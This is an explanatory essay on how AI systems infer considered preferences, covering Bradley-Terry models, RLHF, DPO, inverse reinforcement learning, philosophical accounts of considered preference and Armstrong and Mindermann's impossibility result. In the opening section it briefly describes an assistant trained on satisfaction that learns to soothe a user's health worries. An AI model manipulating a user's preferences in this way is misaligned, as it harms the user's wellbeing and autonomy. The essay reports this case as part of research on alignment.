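# How AI systems infer considered preferences from choices and changing feedback

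## How preference models learn from choices and feedback

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they choose, rate and ask for. Recommender systems use it to pick the next video or product, and developers of language-model assistants use it to train models to give answers that people like. The evidence about what a person wants often conflicts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food.

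Alice gave both instructions clearly. Obeying the later one would make the earlier one pointless, since its only purpose was to override later requests, but refusing would hold an adult to a rule she has withdrawn. Carroll and colleagues make the case harder by supposing that the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that during training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up eating badly and feeling fine about it, though this might have horrified her when she made the original request. Every method of learning preferences determines which signal the assistant follows in such a case, often without anyone having decided on it.

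A signal is any observed evidence about a preference, such as a click, a rating, a comparison or an instruction. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what Alice chooses, while a stated preference is one that she reports herself, in a survey, a rating or an instruction. Alice's two messages are both stated preferences, so a rule of trusting what people say over what they do, or the reverse, does not settle her case. Ideally, the assistant would know her considered preference, which is roughly what she would want with adequate information, options, reflection and self-control, but no signal shows this directly.

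A preference model predicts which of several options a person would choose or endorse. It usually does this with a reward model, which is a learned function that gives each option a score, and a simple rule that turns the scores into predicted choices.

### From scores to choices

The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two options, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

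$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If a salad scores 2 for Alice and a burger scores 1, the difference is 1. Since $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, the model predicts that she will pick the salad about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

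The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a score has no meaning on its own. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1. Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the gap from people's choices. If people pick the salad in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap is about 1. The gap is the same whether one person wavered or a hundred people with firm views split 73 to 27, so you can't tell from the fitted scores which happened.

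Boltzmann-rational choice extends the rule to any number of options and adds a dial for how reliably people choose what is best for them. The probability of choosing option $c$ from a set $C$ is

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The rationality parameter, $\beta$, controls how consistently Alice chooses the higher-scoring option. When $\beta$ is 0, she chooses at random. With the salad still one point ahead, she chooses it about 52% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1, 73% when $\beta$ is 1, as before, and more than 99% when $\beta$ is 5.

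A learning system has to work in the other direction, inferring Alice's preference from her choice. It starts by assigning equal probability to her favouring the salad by one point and her favouring the burger by one point, then observes her order the burger once. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability that she favours the burger rises only to 52%. With $\beta$ at 5, it rises to more than 99%. The results differ because each value of $\beta$ is a different assumption about how reliably Alice chooses what she prefers.

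Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that earlier work commonly omits the rationality parameter $\beta$, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixes it by rule of thumb. In their simulations, overestimating $\beta$ did much more damage than underestimating it, because the learner became confident in conclusions drawn from people's mistakes. Doubling every score and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Ghosal and colleagues address this by first estimating $\beta$ from feedback people give towards a goal already given to the system.

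The rule also covers far more than menus. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that a learner can read demonstrations, spoken instructions, physical corrections and even switching a robot off as choices of this kind. The learner needs the set of options the person was choosing from and a mapping from each option to something the robot might do. Someone who hits the off switch could have left the robot running, so the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do scored worse than stopping. Jeon, Milli and Dragan acknowledge a weakness in this approach, which is that the options are often implicit and the designer may guess them wrongly. For example, if the alternative Alice had in mind when she gave her first instruction was "no help at all", the instruction is evidence of a general wish to eat better. If it was "remind me, but let me decide",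 the instruction is evidence that she specifically wanted to bind herself, and her later request should then carry less weight.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies these formulas. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works well when success is easy to score, as in chess, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer. Christiano and colleagues instead learned the reward from people's choices. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. A neural network learned to assign scores that fit those choices, while the agent trained to earn higher scores. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, though it is unclear how anyone would write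 a reward for that by hand.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT.

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The researchers then trained a reward model on the pairs, adjusting it so that the answer people preferred, $y_w$, scored above the one they rejected, $y_l$. The quantity they minimised was the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve given above.
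3. The language model wrote answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores.

In the last step, the training objective subtracts a penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from those of the imitation-trained model it started as. This distance is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Without this penalty, the language model would drift towards strange text that the reward model overrates, since the reward model is only accurate on answers similar to the ones people ranked.

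Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues say the training procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the customers who wrote them wanted. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted other contractors' choices with about 70% accuracy, only slightly below their accuracy on the contractors they were trained on, so the scores reflected preferences the contractors shared, but nothing particular to Alice.

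The basic recipe is still in use. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on training robots, presents Bradley-Terry as the starting point for fitting rewards to comparisons. According to Lambert's RLHF course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone who collects preference data trains on pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer, even when the labeller used a finer scale. The training data then doesn't show whether the labeller found the two answers nearly equal or very far apart.

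### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF is cumbersome because it requires training a reward model, then having the language model repeatedly generate text while a second, often unstable, training process adjusts it to score higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used algebra to show that most of this is unnecessary.

Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, $\pi$ for the model in training, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the KL penalty. (Most papers write $\beta$ for this as well, confusingly, since it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.) For any reward function $r$, the model that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form:

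$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

In words, take the starting model's probability for each answer, scale it up or down according to the answer's reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

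Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. The preference probability then depends only on how much more or less likely each answer has become since training began. The developer can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is stronger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

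In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimization (DPO) did as well as or better than the standard RLHF method at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. But DPO changes less than it seems to about how Alice's preferences are inferred. It removes the separate reward model, but the language model still represents a reward implicitly, and DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry model of how people choose as RLHF. If that model misdescribes the people who supplied the comparisons, DPO has the same error.

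### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Suppose instead that the assistant never asks Alice anything and only records what she orders. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour like this. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for optimal behaviour. Later work extended it to approximately optimal behaviour, usually using the Boltzmann rule. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done, just as a comparison is a choice between two answers.

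An inferred reward can carry over to new situations, unlike a list of past actions. If the assistant knows that Alice picks salads for her health, it can suggest another healthy dish when the restaurant has no salad. But many reward functions yield the same behaviour, which is why *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem of inferring the reward ill-posed. A month of salads fits a taste for salad, a wish to lose weight, or a dislike of the burger bar's delivery fee. It even fits a reward of zero for everything, which would make any behaviour optimal.

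Comparisons have a version of this problem too. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, observes that people choose partly by looking ahead, so a choice between two dishes may reflect how each will later affect the diner's health. A learner that treats the choice as a judgment of the dish itself mistakes a means for an end. Van Roy gives an example from Christiano and colleagues' experiments with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. Human judges liked clips of climbing, so the fitted reward function assigned value to the climb itself, and the trained agent went up the ladder and stayed there.

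Lambert finds it odd that inverse reinforcement learning is largely absent from RLHF practice, given how close the two ideas are. Recommender systems do rely on behaviour, but according to Carroll and colleagues, those trained by reinforcement learning generally use engagement, such as clicks, as the reward itself instead of inferring a reward from it.

### Two assumptions

The standard forms of these methods assume that people's choices differ from their preferences only by random error. They also assume that those preferences stay fixed, so every signal is evidence about the same preferences, regardless of when it arrived.

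Random error averages out over many choices. Suppose Alice orders a burger ten nights in a row, and the system again weighs a one-point preference for burgers against a one-point preference for salad, with $\beta$ at 1. Each order multiplies the odds in favour of burgers by $e$, about 2.7, so after ten orders the odds are roughly 22,000 to 1. That inference would be sound if any errors in her choices were independent. But if Alice orders when she is tired and hungry, and regrets it each morning, the same weakness caused all ten orders. In this case, called failure by impulse, more data only raises the odds on the wrong answer.

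Even honest mistakes cause trouble, because they may not follow the pattern that the formula assumes. Under Bradley-Terry, mistakes are very rare when one option is clearly better. But real labellers misread and misclick on easy questions too, so Christiano and colleagues had to include a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

The assumption of fixed preferences also fails simply because people change their minds. Lambert notes that preferences drift even during labelling. Alice may have read more about her condition since her first request, or found that one burger a week does her no harm, so her old instruction would be out of date. Such change differs from influence, where the system itself helped bring about the new preference, for example by soothing her worries because soothing responses scored well.

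Alice's request for fast food could be a lapse, a slip of the thumb, a change of mind, or the product of months of reassurance. A standard preference model scores it the same in every case. Newer feedback would help if she has changed her mind on her own, but it might not if the assistant changed it for her, because the assistant would already have influenced her by the time she gave that feedback.

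## What makes a preference considered

Calling Alice's fast-food order a lapse requires a standard that the order failed to meet. Philosophers and economists usually define that standard as what the person would want under better conditions for choosing. They disagree about what those conditions are, and the same person can want different things under different conditions, so a system that aims at considered preferences has to choose which conditions to use.

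### Rival definitions

Many definitions of a considered preference depend on how well informed the person is. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt judged whether a desire was rational by whether it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his name for picturing the relevant facts vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments. By this test, a desire can be rational however strange it looks to other people.

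Peter Railton argues in *Moral Realism* (1986) that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of her would want her to want, given her actual position. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. A Lonnie who knew this would want him to drink clear fluids. The informed self must advise the actual person rather than choose for itself, because their needs differ. For example, someone who knew every street in a city wouldn't need a map, but she would want her lost self to buy one.

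In a 1977 essay, the economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he later contrasted actual preferences with "informed" ones and devoted a section to drug addiction.

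Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) focuses on one kind of desire about desires, wanting a certain desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt was explaining free will, not welfare, but others can use this idea as a test, counting a preference as considered if the person wants to be moved by it. Neither his account nor this test relies on a hypothetical self.

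*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the ...* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) defines considered preferences on online platforms as the choices people would make with "adequate information, a richer option set, and sufficient self-control". Many users dislike the outrage in their feeds but engage with it anyway. They may underestimate how much it harms them over time, have nothing better to look at, or give in to impulse, and the three conditions in the definition address these explanations in turn. The condition about options is unusual. "Adequate", "richer" and "sufficient" are vague, so someone has to decide how much improvement is enough.

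### Three hard cases

Frankfurt's test gives the clearest answer for a smoker who knows the risks and wants to quit. He has a desire to smoke and a desire to stop, and he wants to act on the desire to stop, so his considered preference is to quit. Frankfurt's own central example was similar, an unwilling drug addict. The test would give the opposite answer for a contented smoker who is glad of his craving. Harsanyi's conditions and those of Lazar and colleagues probably also favour quitting for the unwilling smoker, since he would presumably do what he already says he wants if he were calm and had enough self-control.

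Brandt's test is less reliable in the smoker's case. He already has the facts, and because nicotine sustains his craving, it might survive any amount of vivid reflection. The craving would then count as rational, along with his wish to quit. Railton avoids this result by asking what the smoker's informed self would want for him, given that he has the craving. The informed self might even recommend cutting down slowly.

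Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when poor options cause someone to want less, through a process they neither notice nor control. For example, a woman who grew up where girls leave school at twelve may have an adaptive preference if she says, calmly and sincerely, that she never wanted more education. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training yourself to want what you can have.

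She could meet all of Harsanyi's conditions without changing her mind. She could also meet Frankfurt's, since whatever shrank her desire for schooling may also have shrunk any wish to desire it. Giving her more options now may not be enough, because she might well refuse a college place if one were offered tomorrow. She would have needed those options while growing up, and it's hard to know what she would want if she had had them, or why those wants should bind her now. Elster looks at how the preference formed, which none of the definitions above does directly. But a preference isn't mistaken just because it formed when options were poor. People often make peace with their limits, and an adviser would need more evidence than her childhood to tell her that her contentment isn't really hers.

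The last case is a choice that changes the person making it. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses deciding whether to have a first child. You can learn how much other parents sleep and how satisfied they say they are, but Paul argues that you can't know what parenthood will be like for you until you experience it, and the experience may change what you care about. This is a serious problem for defining considered preferences by full information. An informed self that has lived through parenthood has a parent's preferences, while one that has lived a childless life may have different ones, and each may be glad of the life it had. Adding self-control or careful reasoning doesn't help, and neither does endorsement, which can differ before and after the choice. There may be no considered preference of the required kind for an adviser to find. Paul suggests that people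 can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover who they would become.

### Why an adviser should serve it

Despite these difficulties, there is a natural argument for serving considered preferences:

1. An adviser should help people do well by their own standards, not the adviser's.
2. People's choices sometimes fall short of their own standards, because attention, information, reasoning power and self-control are limited.
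3. What someone would choose without those limits shows what her standards favour.
4. There is a definite answer to what she would choose, and the adviser can make a reasonable estimate of it.
5. So when her choice and her considered preference differ, the adviser should serve the considered preference.

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein rely on something close to considered preferences when they defend arranging choices so as to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In their standard example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food stands out on the counter. Some food has to stand out, so the director may as well make it the fruit.

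The argument works well in some cases. When energy suppliers sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, a customer who picks the more expensive one has almost certainly made a mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept this example but deny that it generalises. The tariffs have an objective ranking because a lower price is better for anyone buying the same electricity, but there is no such ranking of cake and fruit.

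### The missing inner chooser

Infante and colleagues dispute that there is a definite answer to what a person would choose without her limitations. They call the attempt to recover that answer preference purification, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In one experiment they discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Being told you own a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than double, but that doesn't establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

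They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has unlimited information, intelligence, memory and self-control but otherwise resembles an ordinary customer called Joe. Joe takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If his reasons don't settle how to weigh health against enjoyment, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination, which is the same as Joe's. His choice can therefore also depend on which item is at the front. He could force himself to adopt a fixed ranking, but he might have to do so arbitrarily, and it would be odd to say that this ranking had been hidden in Joe all along.

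Reflection doesn't always help either. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. The first was between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Savage initially preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2.5 million in the second. His own theory ruled out that combination, because the two choices differ only in what happens in 89 cases out of 100, and in those cases both options in each choice pay the same. After thinking it over, he reversed his second preference and said he had corrected an error. But the theory required only consistency, and reversing the first preference would also have achieved that. Infante and colleagues see no reason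 to think that his reasoning led to the uniquely correct answer.

Hausman replied that we can tell what Joe really prefers without assuming an inner chooser. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then fruit matters more to him. *'On the Econ within'* (2016), by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, answers by comparing Joe's views in two situations. In front of the mirror, Joe looks at his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he thinks that small pleasures matter too, and that people can follow their resolutions too strictly. If he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted having the fruit. Asking Joe which view reflects his true self doesn't settle the matter, because his answer may also depend on the situation in which he is asked.

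Another reply is to define the considered preference as whatever Joe would prefer if his beliefs, intentions and preferences were consistent with one another. This avoids the inner chooser because it doesn't describe any process that produces the preference. But there are usually several ways to make a set of attitudes consistent, as Savage's case shows, and consistency alone doesn't determine which to use.

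The objection is strong when a person has no further reasons for a choice, as with the mug. It is weaker for the smoker, who may reject his craving in almost every situation except when he feels it. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that a model with a far-sighted system and an impulsive one may fit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. They don't object to turning inconsistent choices into a single ranking for practical purposes, so long as nobody claims to have discovered what the person really wanted. The scores in a reward model could also be used without that claim.

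### The paternalism objection

Even if Joe has a considered preference for fruit, it doesn't follow that anyone may steer him towards it. Hausman and Brynn Welch, whose views Infante and colleagues discuss, define autonomy as a person's control over her own evaluations and choices. Giving Joe reasons to eat fruit respects that control, but exploiting his habit of taking whatever is at the front does not, even when it is for his own good. So Hausman accepts purified preferences as a way to measure welfare but has serious doubts about nudges.

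Thaler and Sunstein respond that some influence is unavoidable, because a cafeteria director has to put the food somewhere. That is a fair point, and it applies equally to a ranked feed, which must put something first. It is much less persuasive for an assistant that can tell the smoker what it has noticed and ask him what he wants to do. Even in the cafeteria, the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify every kind, since the director could rotate the dishes.

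Robert Sugden's alternative is to judge policies by the opportunities they give people, whether or not those people have coherent preferences. People who know that their choices vary with context might still want others to respect those choices. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms of the field and argues that his alternative has its own limitations.

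### Counting choices instead of purifying them

An earlier proposal does without hidden preferences. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe each choice situation as a pair $(X, d)$. Here $X$ is the set of options and $d$ covers conditions that may sway the choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf, such as the order of the dishes. Let $C(X,d)$ be the options the person is willing to choose in that situation, and $G$ the collection of situations that count. Then, roughly, $x$ is better for her than $y$ if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

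$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d) \in G \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

Suppose someone values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. In both situations she takes the mug over $2 and $10 over the mug, so those comparisons are settled. Offered $5, she takes the money when choosing but keeps the mug when selling, so the criterion leaves that comparison open. That seems right, since her choices reveal little about which she prefers.

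The criterion can leave much open, so Bernheim and Rangel allow some choices to be removed from $G$, mainly when the person misperceived her options through a failure of attention, memory, forecasting or learning. For example, when American visitors to Britain look left and step in front of a car coming from the right, their choice does not show that they wanted to be hit. On addiction, Bernheim and Rangel cite neuroscientific evidence that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when cues associated with the drug are present. On this reasoning, the smoker's decision not to keep cigarettes at home would count, but his decision to buy a packet when he smells smoke outside a pub might not.

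An analyst doesn't always need proof to set a choice aside. Where reasonable people would agree that a situation makes clear thinking difficult, the analyst may treat the choice as "provisionally suspect", and others can check whether including it changes the conclusion. This is practical, but it also gives a platform some room to discard choices it finds inconvenient. Infante and colleagues regard removing suspect choices as a form of purification, though it ranks options only where the remaining choices agree.

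The smoker can't settle which of his choices should count just by making another choice, as Bernheim and Rangel explain. Suppose he chooses one thing in advance and the opposite in the moment. If he also decides in advance which choice should prevail, he makes that decision at the same distance from the moment as his first choice, so it can't be a neutral way to decide between the two. He could make a further choice about whether to trust that decision, but the same question would arise about the further choice. Frankfurt's test faces a similar difficulty, since it needs an explanation of why a desire about desires should have more authority than the desires it is about.

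This criterion does not help a woman who left school at twelve. If she understands the offer of a college place and declines it every time, then by this criterion declining is better for her.

### Values and roles

All these proposals assume that an adviser should serve people's preferences, perhaps after some improvement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a mistake. A preference only ranks options, without the reasons for the ranking. People construct their preferences from values such as health, beauty or honesty, so a system that learns only the ranking is unlikely to extend it to new options in ways they would endorse.

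One proposal is to model a decision in three stages. The person evaluates each option by each value that bears on it, weighs the values against one another where she can, and then decides. The weighing sometimes fails. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy where she is at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. A single score for each option can't represent this, because either the two scores are equal or one is higher.

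Preferences also change over time and conflict across contexts, so it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to match them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, and the people affected by the assistant should negotiate and agree on what that standard involves. The researchers would keep reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values against one another.

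A defender of preferences can accept much of this. If people construct their preferences, a considered preference could be one that they construct well, with the relevant values in view and enough time to weigh them. Preference models can also handle incomparable options by keeping several scores or leaving a pair unranked, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend formats that do this. An assistant that follows role norms still has to infer what people want, such as whether the smoker wants to quit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that judging whether an action was helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped.

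Role norms can add a rule for how an assistant should act when it can't infer which preference is the considered one. Under such a norm, the assistant might remind a smoker of his resolution to quit once and then do as he asks, without deciding which of his desires is the real one. But people will disagree about that norm too, and a norm agreed on by everyone affected could still favour an assistant that this smoker finds insufferable.

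### What a system would have to observe

Clicks and purchases don't show whether someone's preference meets any of these definitions. Meaning Labs points out in an undated comment that observed choices mix what people find meaningful with what they do under pressure or out of habit.

To apply Brandt's definition, a system would need to identify which desires last after a person has absorbed the facts. It would have to compare her choices before and after she learns something, and check that she absorbed it. Railton's definition would also require evidence of what informed people want for those in her position. If the person smokes, former smokers could plausibly provide that evidence, provided that they resemble her in the ways that matter. People who have made a transformative choice can report how it went, but they judge it by the preferences it gave them.

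To apply Harsanyi's conditions, a system needs a record of the chooser's state of mind. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. A system that logged only the snacks would miss this pattern. Logging the time of day would reveal it, but not whether workers chose more rationally when hungry or when full.

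Frankfurt's test depends on what people want to be moved by, which they can state or show by restricting themselves, for instance by blocking an app. The definition Lazar and colleagues use requires knowing which options a person noticed and what she would choose from a wider range. To learn this, a recommender would have to show her more than the options it already predicts she will click. She may also value things that no click can express, such as a public sphere that supports democratic debate.

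Bernheim and Rangel's criterion requires observing a person choose among the same options under different conditions, along with evidence beyond those choices about when the person misunderstood the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone reveal enough about people's values, and see people's reasons as the missing evidence. They suggest that language models could supply some of this evidence as part of a more structured model of how people decide, because language models have learned from human text how people use words like "helpful" and "honest".

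## Inferring preferences from mistaken choices

Suppose a system could predict exactly what Alice would order in every possible situation, whether she was hungry or full, alone or with friends. More data about her behaviour would add nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the system still could not work out what she wants. It would also have to know how good she is at getting what she wants, and her behaviour doesn't reveal that separately from her preferences.

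### Three explanations of the same orders

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ scores each action in each situation, and represents what she wants. The planner $p$ is a map from reward functions to policies, where a policy $\pi$ specifies what she does in every situation. All her rationality and all her biases belong to the planner. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if

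$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$. Suppose that Alice always orders a burger. At least three pairs explain this perfectly:

- A rational planner picks the action with the highest reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever Alice actually does and 0 for everything else. She likes burgers, so she orders them.
- An anti-rational planner picks the action with the lowest reward, and the reward function is the negative of the one above. She hates burgers, and she reliably picks what she hates most.
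- An indifferent planner produces the same orders whatever reward function it is given, and the reward is 0 for everything. She wants nothing in particular and orders burgers anyway.

Any reward function will fit if you pair it with a planner that ignores it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also has to choose among many reward functions, but an observer can often narrow the choice by watching a rational person in more environments. That doesn't help here, since $\pi$ already covers every situation. Not knowing the right reward function can also lead the system to serve Alice badly. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the system chooses for Alice, under some reward function it falls short of the best available policy by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

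A fourth explanation is that Alice wants to eat well but orders burgers because she is tired every evening. This is plausible, unlike the explanation that she orders burgers because she hates them, and it fits her orders exactly as well as the explanation that she likes burgers.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this remedy using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps.

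1. Any pair that explains Alice's behaviour contains that behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A programmer who already has a program for the behaviour can build any of the three pairs above by adding a few lines to it.
3. The three pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
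4. Take any other pair, including the correct one, and reverse the sign of the reward function while making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer.

It follows that a preference for simplicity can't even distinguish what Alice wants from its exact opposite.

They also conjecture, with supporting examples, that a sensible explanation is more complex than the three simple ones, so a system that favoured simplicity would reject it. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A planner that reproduced this bias would have to specify how large the shift is and why it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The conclusion about opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the correct explanation were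 among the simplest, its negative would be too.

An explanation's complexity depends on the programming language used to express it, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. One could design a language in which the correct explanation is very short, but only by already knowing that explanation. Simplicity also fails to identify the correct explanation when it is measured by a program's running time as well as its length.

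An observer can narrow the possibilities by assuming something about people that doesn't come from observing them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as acting reasonably. The assumption that people get what they want more often than its opposite rules out the anti-rational planner. The assumption that Alice would order differently if she wanted something different rules out the indifferent one. To distinguish a taste for burgers from a nightly lapse, an observer needs a more specific assumption, such as that people make less reliable decisions when tired. The definitions of a considered preference in the previous section are also normative assumptions.

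People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree, so they must share some of them, but not all. When the psychologists Slovic and Tversky gave people Allais's choices between gambles, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

An observer could also infer preferences from how someone reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who decides to call. She may want to win the money and call because of the odds. Or she may want her opponent to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and call because his confidence has convinced her that he holds the better cards. These opposite goals lead to the same call. An observer who could read her reasoning could tell them apart by checking whether she calculated probabilities or studied his behaviour. With a human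 brain, however, the observer would first have to know which processes represent "the odds" and which represent "his confidence".

### Writing the mistakes into the model

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) explicitly assume that the agent fits one of a small family of planning models with known human weaknesses. They then use Bayesian inference to find which combinations of preferences and weaknesses would make the observed actions likely.

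One weakness is false belief. The other is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for only

$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

of its full value, where $k$ measures impatience. Someone who discounts like this may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100. A naive planner doesn't see this coming, while a sophisticated planner does.

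The main example is a walk to lunch. A walker takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, even though another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. A simple preference is hard to square with this choice, because if she wanted doughnuts, she should have gone to the closer branch, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

An example with $k = 1$ shows how discounting explains this. A doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −9 one step later, when she regrets it. The café meal is worth 8 one step after arrival. The closer doughnut branch is 3 steps away, the branch on the route to the café is 4, and the café is 6. At the start, she values the café at $8/8 = 1$ and the closer branch at $10/4 - 9/5 = 0.7$, so she heads for the café. Three steps later, the branch on the route is one step away. She now values a doughnut at $10/2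 - 9/3 = 2$ and the café at only $8/5 = 1.6$, so she goes into the doughnut shop.

A sophisticated walker with the same preferences would know that the direct route ends in a doughnut, which is worth only $10/5 - 9/6 = 0.5$ from the start. Suppose she can avoid the shop by taking an 8-step route to the café. She takes that route because it is worth $8/10 = 0.8$, more than the closer doughnut branch at 0.7.

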